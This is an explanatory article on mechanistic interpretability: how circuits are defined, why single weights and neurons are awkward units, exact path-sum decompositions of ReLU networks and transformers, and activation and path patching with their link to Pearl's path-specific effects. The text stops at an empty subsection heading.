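# Decomposing neural networks into input-to-output pathways: circuits, how they are traced, and why they are hard to define

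## What a pathway is, and why neurons and single weights are poor units

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training repeatedly makes small corrections to the weights until the network produces good outputs on example inputs, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the trained weights perform. Much of the work in this field is finding pathways, which are routes from parts of the input, through some of the network's internal parts, to the output. Researchers look for pathways to learn which parts of the input and which weights jointly produced a given output.

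Most of a network's weights take part in computing any given output, so listing the weights involved is useless as an explanation. Researchers hope that most of this arithmetic hardly matters to any one output, and that the rest is small enough to study. Whether it is small depends a good deal on what one counts as a part of the network.

### From network to graph

The smallest part that computes anything is the neuron. It takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

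h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number h is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer. In older image classifiers such as InceptionV1, the activations of one layer are roughly the inputs to the next.

Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

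Two kinds of part do the processing. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: it computes which tokens to draw on, and carries something from there to the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector out into a longer list of neurons, applies the nonlinearity, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. One transformer layer is a set of heads followed by an MLP. If a stands for the summed output of the heads and m for the output of the MLP, layer i updates the stream r like this:

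r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The network's computation graph has a node for every part and an edge wherever one part reads what another wrote. Because the stream is a running sum, a head in the tenth layer has an edge from every head and every MLP in the nine layers before it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that what a node or an edge stands for depends on the architecture and on the granularity the user picks. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work, treats heads, MLPs and individual neurons as components of such a graph. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give the two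 extremes as one node for the whole network and one node per neuron, which makes roughly a billion nodes.

The parts of a network need to be considered jointly because the effects of removing them one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them all. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has an activation of 1 when both inputs are 1. Setting either input to 0 reduces the activation to 0, so each input seems to account for the entire result, and the two shares add up to 2. If the computation is instead 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the result is again 1, but removing either input alone changes nothing, so the shares add up to 0, even though removing both reduces the result to 0.

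### Two meanings of "circuit"

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation graph that researchers consider responsible for something the network does. The two papers that most later work cites for this idea differ on which graph to use and on what the subgraph is responsible for.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weights between them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of neurons (often just one neuron) that stands for something in the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. An edge connects two features in adjacent layers. Its value is the trained weight if both features are single neurons, or n₁Wn₂ᵀ for directions n₁ and n₂, where W is the weight matrix between the layers. One of the paper's examples, from InceptionV1, is a circuit that combines features for windows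 at the top of the field of view and wheels at the bottom into a car detector. The definition doesn't refer to a task, and the circuit is the same whatever image the network is shown. The test of understanding a circuit is to predict what will change after an edit to the weights.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) started from a behaviour instead. GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and they looked for the parts of the model responsible. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation and whose edges are the interactions between those terms, and defined a circuit as any subgraph responsible for a behaviour. The circuit they found uses 26 attention heads and includes 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position. They noted that their definition is coarser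 than Olah and colleagues'.

The two circuits differ in kind as well as in coarseness. The car circuit ends in the middle of InceptionV1 and is not by itself responsible for any of the network's outputs. The name circuit reaches the output but contains no features. Each of its heads consists of four matrices, and knowing that a head is in the circuit does not reveal which directions in those matrices carry a name. The name circuit is also defined for a particular set of sentences, so the subgraph may change with the task even when the weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact while tracing and testing the circuit, so their 26 heads perform the task with every MLP still running.

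Later authors have mixed the two usages. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a node can be a neuron or a learned feature. They count the same unit at another token position as a separate node, and they let both nodes and edges vary from one input to the next. Sun and Toneva require only a causal graph with a route from the input to a variable that reproduces the model's output on the task. A one-node graph meets this requirement, so a circuit in their sense always exists and is never unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits researchers find vary with how they define the graph, select edges and measure success. Some people now think this is the main problem. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a theory of how circuits compete during training. The theory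 took for granted where one circuit stops and another begins, and he concluded that this was "the deep source of confusion".

### A single weight is too small

One reason a list of weights is a poor description of a pathway is that a weight means nothing without its neighbours. Olah and colleagues looked at the connection from an early curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later one of the same orientation. It is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, in which the large positive ones lie along a curve and the ones around them are small or negative. The grid is easy to read once you know that there is a curve detector at each end, but you couldn't interpret one of the 25 weights without the other 24 and the labels at the ends.

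Single weights are also poor units because they can change a lot while the network's function stays exactly the same. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant b by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves every output of the network unchanged. An incoming weight of 0.2 becomes 20 and an outgoing weight of 3 becomes 0.03, but their product along the route is still 0.6. Newer models mostly use gated neurons, which multiply a gate by a second weighted sum, and the same rescaling works on the weights of that second sum. A ranking of single weights by size therefore depends partly on arbitrary scaling.

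The problem is worse in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If R is the rotation, each writing matrix picks up a factor R and each reading matrix a factor Rᵀ, and these cancel because RᵀR is the identity. (The normalisation step in between can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.) The rotation changes practically every individual weight that touches the stream, including the sign of some.

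We can't choose the basis freely for the neurons inside an MLP. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before ReLU gives a different result from mixing them after it. For this reason, the neurons are said to form a privileged basis. This is a decent argument for taking neurons as the units, and it doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Layers, heads and neurons are too mixed

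Whole layers are clearly too big to be useful units. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on the name task, except when they removed the first. When they knocked out the other eleven together, the model could not do the task. These results don't show which of the thousands of neurons in those layers mattered. Attention heads have a similar problem on a smaller scale. The name circuit contains induction heads, which were known from earlier work for continuing repeated sequences, but here their output helps to mark a name as a duplicate.

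Neurons are also poor units because a single neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether some subtle property united these, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons make pathways harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine individually.

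Their explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. For example, two neurons can store three features as unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, taking the dot product with each vector gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. If two features are present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as the features seldom occur together, but at least one of the two neurons now responds to all three. The tradeoff is much better in high dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Olah and colleagues gave the example of their car detector, which the next layer of InceptionV1 seemed to spread over a set of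 neurons that mostly detect dogs.

This account persuaded much of the field to stop using neurons as units and train substitutes for them. Cammarata, who helped write it, is among those who now dispute it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata retracts the car example. Superposition requires a later part of the network to recover the car from the dog neurons, and according to Cammarata nothing does. The essay attributes much of the difficulty in interpreting neurons to the old architecture. It reports that modern design changes, with the same size and training data, raise the share of easily interpreted neurons in InceptionV1's last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations,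 taken separately) have one main function. Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing".

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. They still concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) held the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent in 23 open models. As models in the Gemma 3 family get larger, the share of neurons they need per token falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

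Some of the disagreement comes from whether neurons are judged by their inputs or their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output. They found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead, where the need for compression is much greater. Figures from Elhage and colleagues fit that view. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions,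 so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions.

The case against neurons as units is weaker than it looked a few years ago, at least inside MLPs, but it still applies to pathways. The John neuron lies on one route that starts from password software and on another that starts from scripture, and some of its incoming weights presumably matter for one and hardly at all for the other. Naming the neuron doesn't identify which weights matter on each route. A suitable unit would be larger than a weight, and in places smaller than a neuron or spread across several.

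### Three choices behind every claim

Saying that a pathway produced an output requires choosing what the nodes are, what it means to remove one, and which inputs the claim covers, even if these choices go unstated.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sorts the field by what researchers try to explain, from single neurons through circuits of components to the geometry of large populations of units. A circuit's nodes can also be learned features or pieces of the weights. Even a seemingly trivial choice of nodes can greatly change the circuit. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B ("the parents *are*", "the parent *is*"), once with the MLPs' neurons as nodes and once with the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, one matrix multiplication later. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. The researchers suspect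 that the neurons' privileged basis is the reason.

Removal needs a definition because a network has no off switch for its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the importance of a set of parts S on an input x as

s(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to h̃))

where f is the model, M is a score such as the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, and h̃ is whatever value one puts in place of the true activation. Everything turns on h̃. Setting it to zero or to an average is ablation. Taking it from a run of the network on a different input is patching. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every sentence in the dataset, and later parts rely on that 5 as a constant. Zeroing the neuron does great harm, while averaging or patching it does none, so the neuron is vital or irrelevant according to taste. Wang and colleagues rejected zeros for roughly this reason and used averages.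 *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers values from other inputs, citing the argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could actually have.

The inputs can be anything from one prompt to all possible text. Wang and colleagues used sentences from 15 templates, on which GPT-2 small prefers the right name 99.3 percent of the time, and their circuit is a claim about sentences of that kind. The choice of inputs also affects what it means to remove a part, because they replaced the part's output with its average over a set of sentences. Every sentence from their templates repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated, and the parts that detect the repetition would have looked less important than they are. They therefore averaged over sentences with three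 unrelated names.

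## Writing the output as an exact sum over paths

For some networks, algebra can divide an output among its pathways without removing any part of the network or choosing a replacement value for it. Multiplying out the weights turns the output into a sum with one term for each route from an input to the output. The sum is exact for every input, but it explains much less about which pathways produced what than its exactness suggests. Some of its problems also affect later methods.

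### Deriving the sum

The simplest case is a linear network, in which neurons add up their weighted inputs and apply no nonlinearity. Suppose it has one hidden layer. Neuron j computes hⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, and the output is y = Σⱼ uⱼhⱼ. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

y = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · wⱼᵢ · uⱼ

Every term belongs to one path, which starts at input i, passes through neuron j and ends at the output. A further layer adds one more weight to each product and one more neuron to choose along the way. For any number of layers,

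y = Σₚ xₚ · vₚ

where p runs over all the paths, xₚ is the input at the start of path p, and vₚ is the product of the weights along it.

Adding ReLU changes this less than one might expect. ReLU(z) equals g·z, where the gate g is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once you know the gates for a particular input x, the network is linear again, with some of its neurons missing:

y(x) = Σₚ xₚ · Aₚ(x) · vₚ

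Here Aₚ(x) is the product of the gates along the path, which is 1 if every neuron on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, prove this formula for fully connected networks without biases. A neuron's bias is a constant b that doesn't multiply an input, so Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, add paths that start at a hidden neuron and have an input of 1. Each of these paths contributes b times the product of the weights from that neuron to the output, but only if every neuron on it is active. Their version of the sum also covers pooling and skip connections (links that bypass a layer), but not attention.

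The rescaling that makes single weights hard to compare leaves path products unchanged. Every path through a rescaled neuron uses one outgoing weight, divided by c, and either one incoming weight or the bias, multiplied by c, so the two factors cancel. The gates also stay the same, because c is positive and cz has the same sign as z. With smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, rescaling preserves the output only roughly. When Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) rescaled untrained GELU networks in *Path-conditioned training*, the outputs changed by about 10 percent in the shallowest networks and 0.1 percent in the deepest.

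### An exact sum that misleads

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show what can go wrong:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, then h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, so y = 2. Both neurons are active, and so are all four paths.

| Path | Input | Product of weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
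| x₁ → h₂ → y | 3 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | −3 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 2, the network's output. The two paths from x₁ cancel, so the whole output comes from the two paths from x₂. x₁ therefore appears not to matter here.

But setting x₁ to 0 gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(−1) = 0, so y falls from 2 to 1. Without x₁, h₂ is inactive, so both paths through it contribute 0, including the path from x₂ that had contributed 1. So half of the output depended on x₁, although the table attributes that half to x₂.

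For positive inputs, this network computes y = x₂ + min(x₁, x₂). The formula shows that x₁ matters because the output reaches 2x₂ only when x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The formula would be hard to guess from the table, even though every number in the table is right. An exact path sum can therefore fail to explain the output, because it correctly describes the arithmetic once the gates are set but leaves out how the inputs set them.

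### The sum for a transformer

Elhage and colleagues worked out a similar sum for small transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. It relies on a division of labour inside each head. A head's four matrices are called Q, K, V and O (for query, key, value and output). If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV xⱼ

The attention Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The head computes a score xᵢᵀQᵀK xⱼ for each position j up to and including i, then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The product QᵀK, called the QK circuit, therefore determines how much weight each position gets, while the product OV, called the OV circuit, determines what information the head moves from those positions.

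The attention numbers play the part that gates play in a ReLU network. You can run the model once, record all of them, and hold them fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer. With one layer of heads, the logits at position i are

UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · U OʰVʰ E tⱼ

where tⱼ identifies the token at position j, E turns tokens into stream vectors, U turns the stream into logits, and h runs over the heads. The first term is the direct path, which goes through no head at all. It can only use the current token to predict the next one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head.

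In a model this small, the expansion explains some behaviour. Each head's effect involves an earlier token, the current token and the next token. The QK circuit connects the earlier token with the current one, and the OV circuit connects the earlier token with the next one, but neither involves all three. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore do the same for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found mistakes of this kind by reading the expanded weights. There is a lot to read, however, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV table for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries.

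With a second layer, the expansion multiplies out two brackets, each containing one term for skipping the layer and one for each of its heads. If both layers have 12 heads, that makes (1 + 12)² = 169 terms. One is the direct path, 24 go through a single head, and 144 go through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call these pairs virtual heads, because each pair behaves like a single head whose attention pattern and OV circuit are the products of those of the two heads. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

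To find out whether virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times, reusing the attention patterns from the first run in the others. In the second run, they saved each head's output without adding it to the stream, so only the direct path contributed to the model's output. Each head therefore worked from the bare token vectors. In the third run, they added the saved outputs to the stream, which gave them the direct path and the single heads without any virtual heads. The 144 virtual heads improved the model's predictions very little, although the researchers thought virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

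Heads can also affect each other in a way that none of the 169 terms shows. Suppose "Potter" occurs early in a text, split into the tokens "Pot" and "ter", and "Pot" has just come up again. An induction head in the second layer attends to the earlier "ter" and raises the logit for "ter". It finds that token because a head in the first layer has marked each position with the preceding token. The path that carries "ter" to the output goes through the induction head alone. The first-layer head changes only where the induction head attends, much as x₁ in the example kept a neuron active without making a net contribution.

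Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by also expanding the attention scores. The score for a second-layer head depends on the stream at two positions, each a sum of 13 pieces, so every such head adds another 169 terms. These terms sum to a score rather than a share of the logits, because softmax is applied afterwards. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also hold attention fixed when they trace paths between learned features, and they acknowledge that this does not explain why the model moved information from one position to another.

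MLPs are another obstacle because their nonlinearity prevents multiplying out. We can still count the routes. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can skip attention or go through one of 12 heads, then skip the MLP or go through it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. Over 12 layers, there are 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, routes, even without distinguishing token positions or individual neurons.

### Short paths in residual networks

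If most of these routes hardly mattered, their number would be less of a problem. The best-known evidence that long routes matter little comes from image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied networks made of blocks that add their output to a running sum, as transformer layers do:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Data can go through each block or around it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths. Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and then deleted blocks one at a time without retraining. Each deletion closes half of the 2⁵⁴ paths, yet most made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Deleting a block that shrinks the image did reduce accuracy, but only modestly. In VGG, an older design with a single route through its layers, deleting any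 one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network left 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number, but the error rate was still only about 0.2. Deleting 20 blocks severely reduced performance.

Veit and colleagues also estimated which paths matter for training. Training corrects the weights by following the gradient, which measures how small changes would affect the error. They sampled paths of each length, measured the gradient that each one carried back to the input, and multiplied the result by the number of paths of that length. A typical path goes through about 27 of the 54 blocks, but almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths. They then trained a new network with a random 23 blocks switched on at each step, so that training used mainly short paths. Its error was 5.96 percent,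 against 6.10 percent for the full network, but the difference was not statistically significant.

They concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of separate networks whose answers are combined. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers some support. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37 percent for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of parameters. This shows that a shallow network can perform about as well as a deep one, but not that the deep one works like a collection of shallow ones.

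There is also a mathematical problem with calling these paths the members of an ensemble. The second block receives y₀ + f₁(y₀), and because f₂ is nonlinear, its output isn't f₂(y₀) plus f₂(f₁(y₀)). At the level of blocks, then, the 2ⁿ paths are routes that data can take, and they don't each contribute a definite amount to the output. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived what the sum looks like instead. They multiplied each block's output by a number λ and expanded the result in powers of λ:

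z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ﹤ⱼ F′ⱼ(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

The λ term contains the blocks acting alone. The λ² term contains pairs of blocks, but it uses the derivative of the later block, F′ⱼ, instead of the composition Fⱼ(Fᵢ(z)) we would expect from the path picture. Terms for longer paths involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. Dherin and Munn think their formula confirms the ensemble view, but say the analogy "is not exact" because the paths share weights. Ordinary residual networks have λ = 1, so the later terms may not be small.

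Language models partly fit the picture of short paths. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed them little, while skipping one in the first half changed them much more. Layers in the second half therefore seem to work mostly independently of each other, which suggests that paths through several of them matter less than paths through one. But unlike most blocks in the image classifier, nearly every layer mattered for predicting the current token.

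### Too many paths, cancellation and gates

In an ordinary ReLU network, each path is a chain of neurons, and the number of paths can be far larger than 26¹². Lebeurrier and colleagues counted the paths in several image classifiers. One with three hidden layers of 500 neurons has about 2 million parameters and 3.84 × 10¹² paths. ResNet-18, a small residual network, has 11.7 million parameters and 2.24 × 10⁵³ paths, and ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ paths. Nobody can list this many paths, but they are easy to count. If every parameter is set to 1, every path product is 1, so a single run of the network adds them up and gives the count.

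Keeping only the largest contributions is unsafe because they can cancel. In the example with two inputs, keeping the two largest, 3 and −3, gives an output of 0, while keeping the two smallest gives the correct answer of 2. Ignoring signs doesn't help much either, because it can overestimate the effect of removing paths. Gonon and colleagues proved that deleting weights changes a network's output by at most the total size of the path products lost, multiplied by the largest input (or by 1, if that is larger). This limit takes only two runs of the network to calculate, so it is useful for deciding which weights to prune. But in the example, deleting both weights that leave x₁ removes two products of size 1, and the largest input is 3. The limit is therefore 6, although the output changes by only 1.

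Gates are a more basic problem, because whether a path is active depends on the whole input, not just the part where the path starts. An experiment by Lakshminarayanan and Singh suggests how much can depend on the gates. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and froze a copy of it. Then they trained a second network of the same shape from scratch, using the frozen copy only to decide which of the second network's neurons were on for each image. It reached 79.68 percent accuracy, compared with 80.32 percent for an ordinary network, though the gap was wider in some of their other tests, up to four percentage points. When the gates came from an untrained network instead, accuracy was about 67 percent.

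Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the useful information in a trained network is stored in its gates. That is probably too strong, since the second network still had to learn its own weights from the labelled images. But the experiment shows that newly learned path products can work nearly as well as the original ones when the old gates are kept. The path sum writes out every product but takes the gates as given.

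The same thing happens in current language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, held the attention, normalisation and gates of several models fixed at their values for one prompt. The model's final vector then becomes a sum with one term per input token, each a matrix times that token's vector. For models in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the sum matched the real output to about one part in a million. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' main directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and to the prediction "most" on the output side. But each set of matrices works only for the exact prompt it was computed from, and even a slight change to the token vectors requires a new set.

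Different sums over paths can reproduce the same output exactly. The gated neurons in Llama compute sigmoid(a) · a · b, where a and b are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs and sigmoid is a function with values between 0 and 1. Golden holds sigmoid(a) · a fixed and follows the paths through b. Holding sigmoid(a) · b fixed and following the paths through a would also reproduce the output exactly. If a depended only on the first token and b only on the second, Golden's choice would attribute the neuron's whole output to the second token, and the alternative would attribute all of it to the first.

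## Intervening on one path at a time

Exact path sums leave out how the input sets the gates, so most researchers instead change a value inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and measure how the output changes. Gates and attention patterns can then respond to the intervention.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find the parts of a model that deal with the landmark, you run the model three times:

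1. Run it on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Do the same with the altered prompt, "The Louvre is in".
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the output of one part (a single MLP, say) with the value saved from the other prompt. Let the model compute everything after that part as usual.

When the third run uses the clean prompt, the part matters for processing the landmark if the logit for "Rome" drops and the logit for "Paris" rises. You then repeat the third run for every other part. Parts that deal with the language of the prompt have nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching them changes little. To find those parts, you would instead patch from an Italian prompt about the Colosseum.

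The third run can go in either direction. Noising puts an altered value for one part into the clean run to test whether that part is necessary. It is if the model no longer gives the right answer. Denoising puts a clean value into the altered run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together. The altered prompts consist of random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves a random word where "Peace" should be. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. So a part can be sufficient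 in this sense even if it does little of the computation.

How much the two directions disagree depends on the prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their importance for the name task, once by noising and once by denoising. The correlation between the rankings was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

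### From nodes to paths

Patching a part affects everything that reads from it, directly or indirectly, so the result mixes all the routes through that part. Take a residual network with two layers, f and g:

a = x + f(x)
y = a + g(a)

Let f(x) = x² and g(a) = ReLU(a − 3). The clean input x = 2 gives f = 4, a = 6, g = 3 and y = 9. The altered input x = 1 gives f = 1, a = 2, g = 0 and y = 2. If we run the network on the clean input but set f to its altered value of 1, y falls from 9 to 3, but we can't tell how much of the fall came from f's direct contribution to the output and how much from its influence on g.

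Path patching separates the two. Wang and colleagues introduced it for attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths in any computation graph. Wherever several parts read the same value, they give each reader its own copy of that value and of everything that went into it. The graph becomes a tree, and every path starts at its own copy of the input:

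y = g(f(x₁) + x₂) + f(x₃) + x₄

With all four copies set to 2, y is still 9. Changing only x₁ to 1 alters the path through f and then g, giving y = 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. Changing only x₃ to 1 alters the path from f straight to the output, giving y = 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. When we patched f as a whole, y fell by 6, and each path accounts for 3 of that.

The software doesn't have to build the full tree, which would be far too large for a deep network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same altered input for every path they change, so many copies compute identical values that the software can reuse. Using one altered input also avoids some strange states. For example, if three identical parts feed an average, giving each one a different altered input would produce an average that the network might never compute from a single input.

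Path patching can also test a whole explanation. You list the paths you think matter, feed the altered input to all the others, and check whether the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this with the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. On their scale, 100 percent means the model's loss is unchanged on every token, and 0 percent means the explanation does no better than patching every path through the induction heads. The standard account scored 28.2 percent. The researchers then added paths through other first-layer heads, paths that let the heads match several preceding words instead of one, and paths that let one head repeat earlier words whether or not they fit the pattern. The score rose to 73.5 percent. This suggests the standard account omits much of what these heads do, though it isn't wrong.

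### The same effect in medicine

Path patching measures a kind of effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had already defined for causes in general. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first appeared in 2001) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect their recovery. You can measure the drug's direct effect on recovery by holding aspirin use fixed. But you can't isolate its effect through aspirin the same way, because no variable can be held fixed to block the direct effect.

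Pearl's solution was to give different routes different values. If x means taking the drug, x* means not taking it, and Z(x) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take while on the drug, the effect through aspirin is

Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

where Y is the patient's recovery. The patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as if they were on it. For an arbitrary set of paths, every variable receives its new value along the chosen edges and its old value along the rest. Pearl calls the result a path-specific effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that path patching computes the same quantity for a system without randomness.

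In medicine, this quantity may be impossible to determine. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and also indirectly because doctors treat it with antibiotics. To find AZT's effect on survival without the part that goes through antibiotics, we would need to know each patient's survival given the pneumonia they would have on AZT and the antibiotics they would receive without AZT. Pneumonia would therefore have to take one value on the direct route and another on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness.

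They proved that no experiment can identify the effect here unless we assume more about how the variables are related (for example, that all the relationships are linear). Their proof constructs two models that predict the same results for every experiment. In terms of pneumonia, two thirds of the patients in the first population get it only if they take AZT, and the other third only if they don't. In the second population, a third get it either way, a third only with AZT, and a third never. In both, two thirds of treated patients and one third of untreated patients get pneumonia, so a trial would give the same results. But AZT changes whether patients get pneumonia for everyone in the first population and only a third of the second, and the path-specific effect depends on this. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes such effects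 as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

The obstacle is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but we can run the same neural network under both conditions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a causal model whose only randomness is the choice of input, so fixing the input and the intervention fixes every activation. We can run both prompts, save both values of the recanting witness, and send one along each route. This matters a great deal for transformers because, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues note, the residual stream provides a route around every part, which creates a recanting witness each time. We can therefore calculate the effect exactly, but doing so puts the network in a state that perhaps no single prompt would produce.

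### Zeros, averages and other prompts

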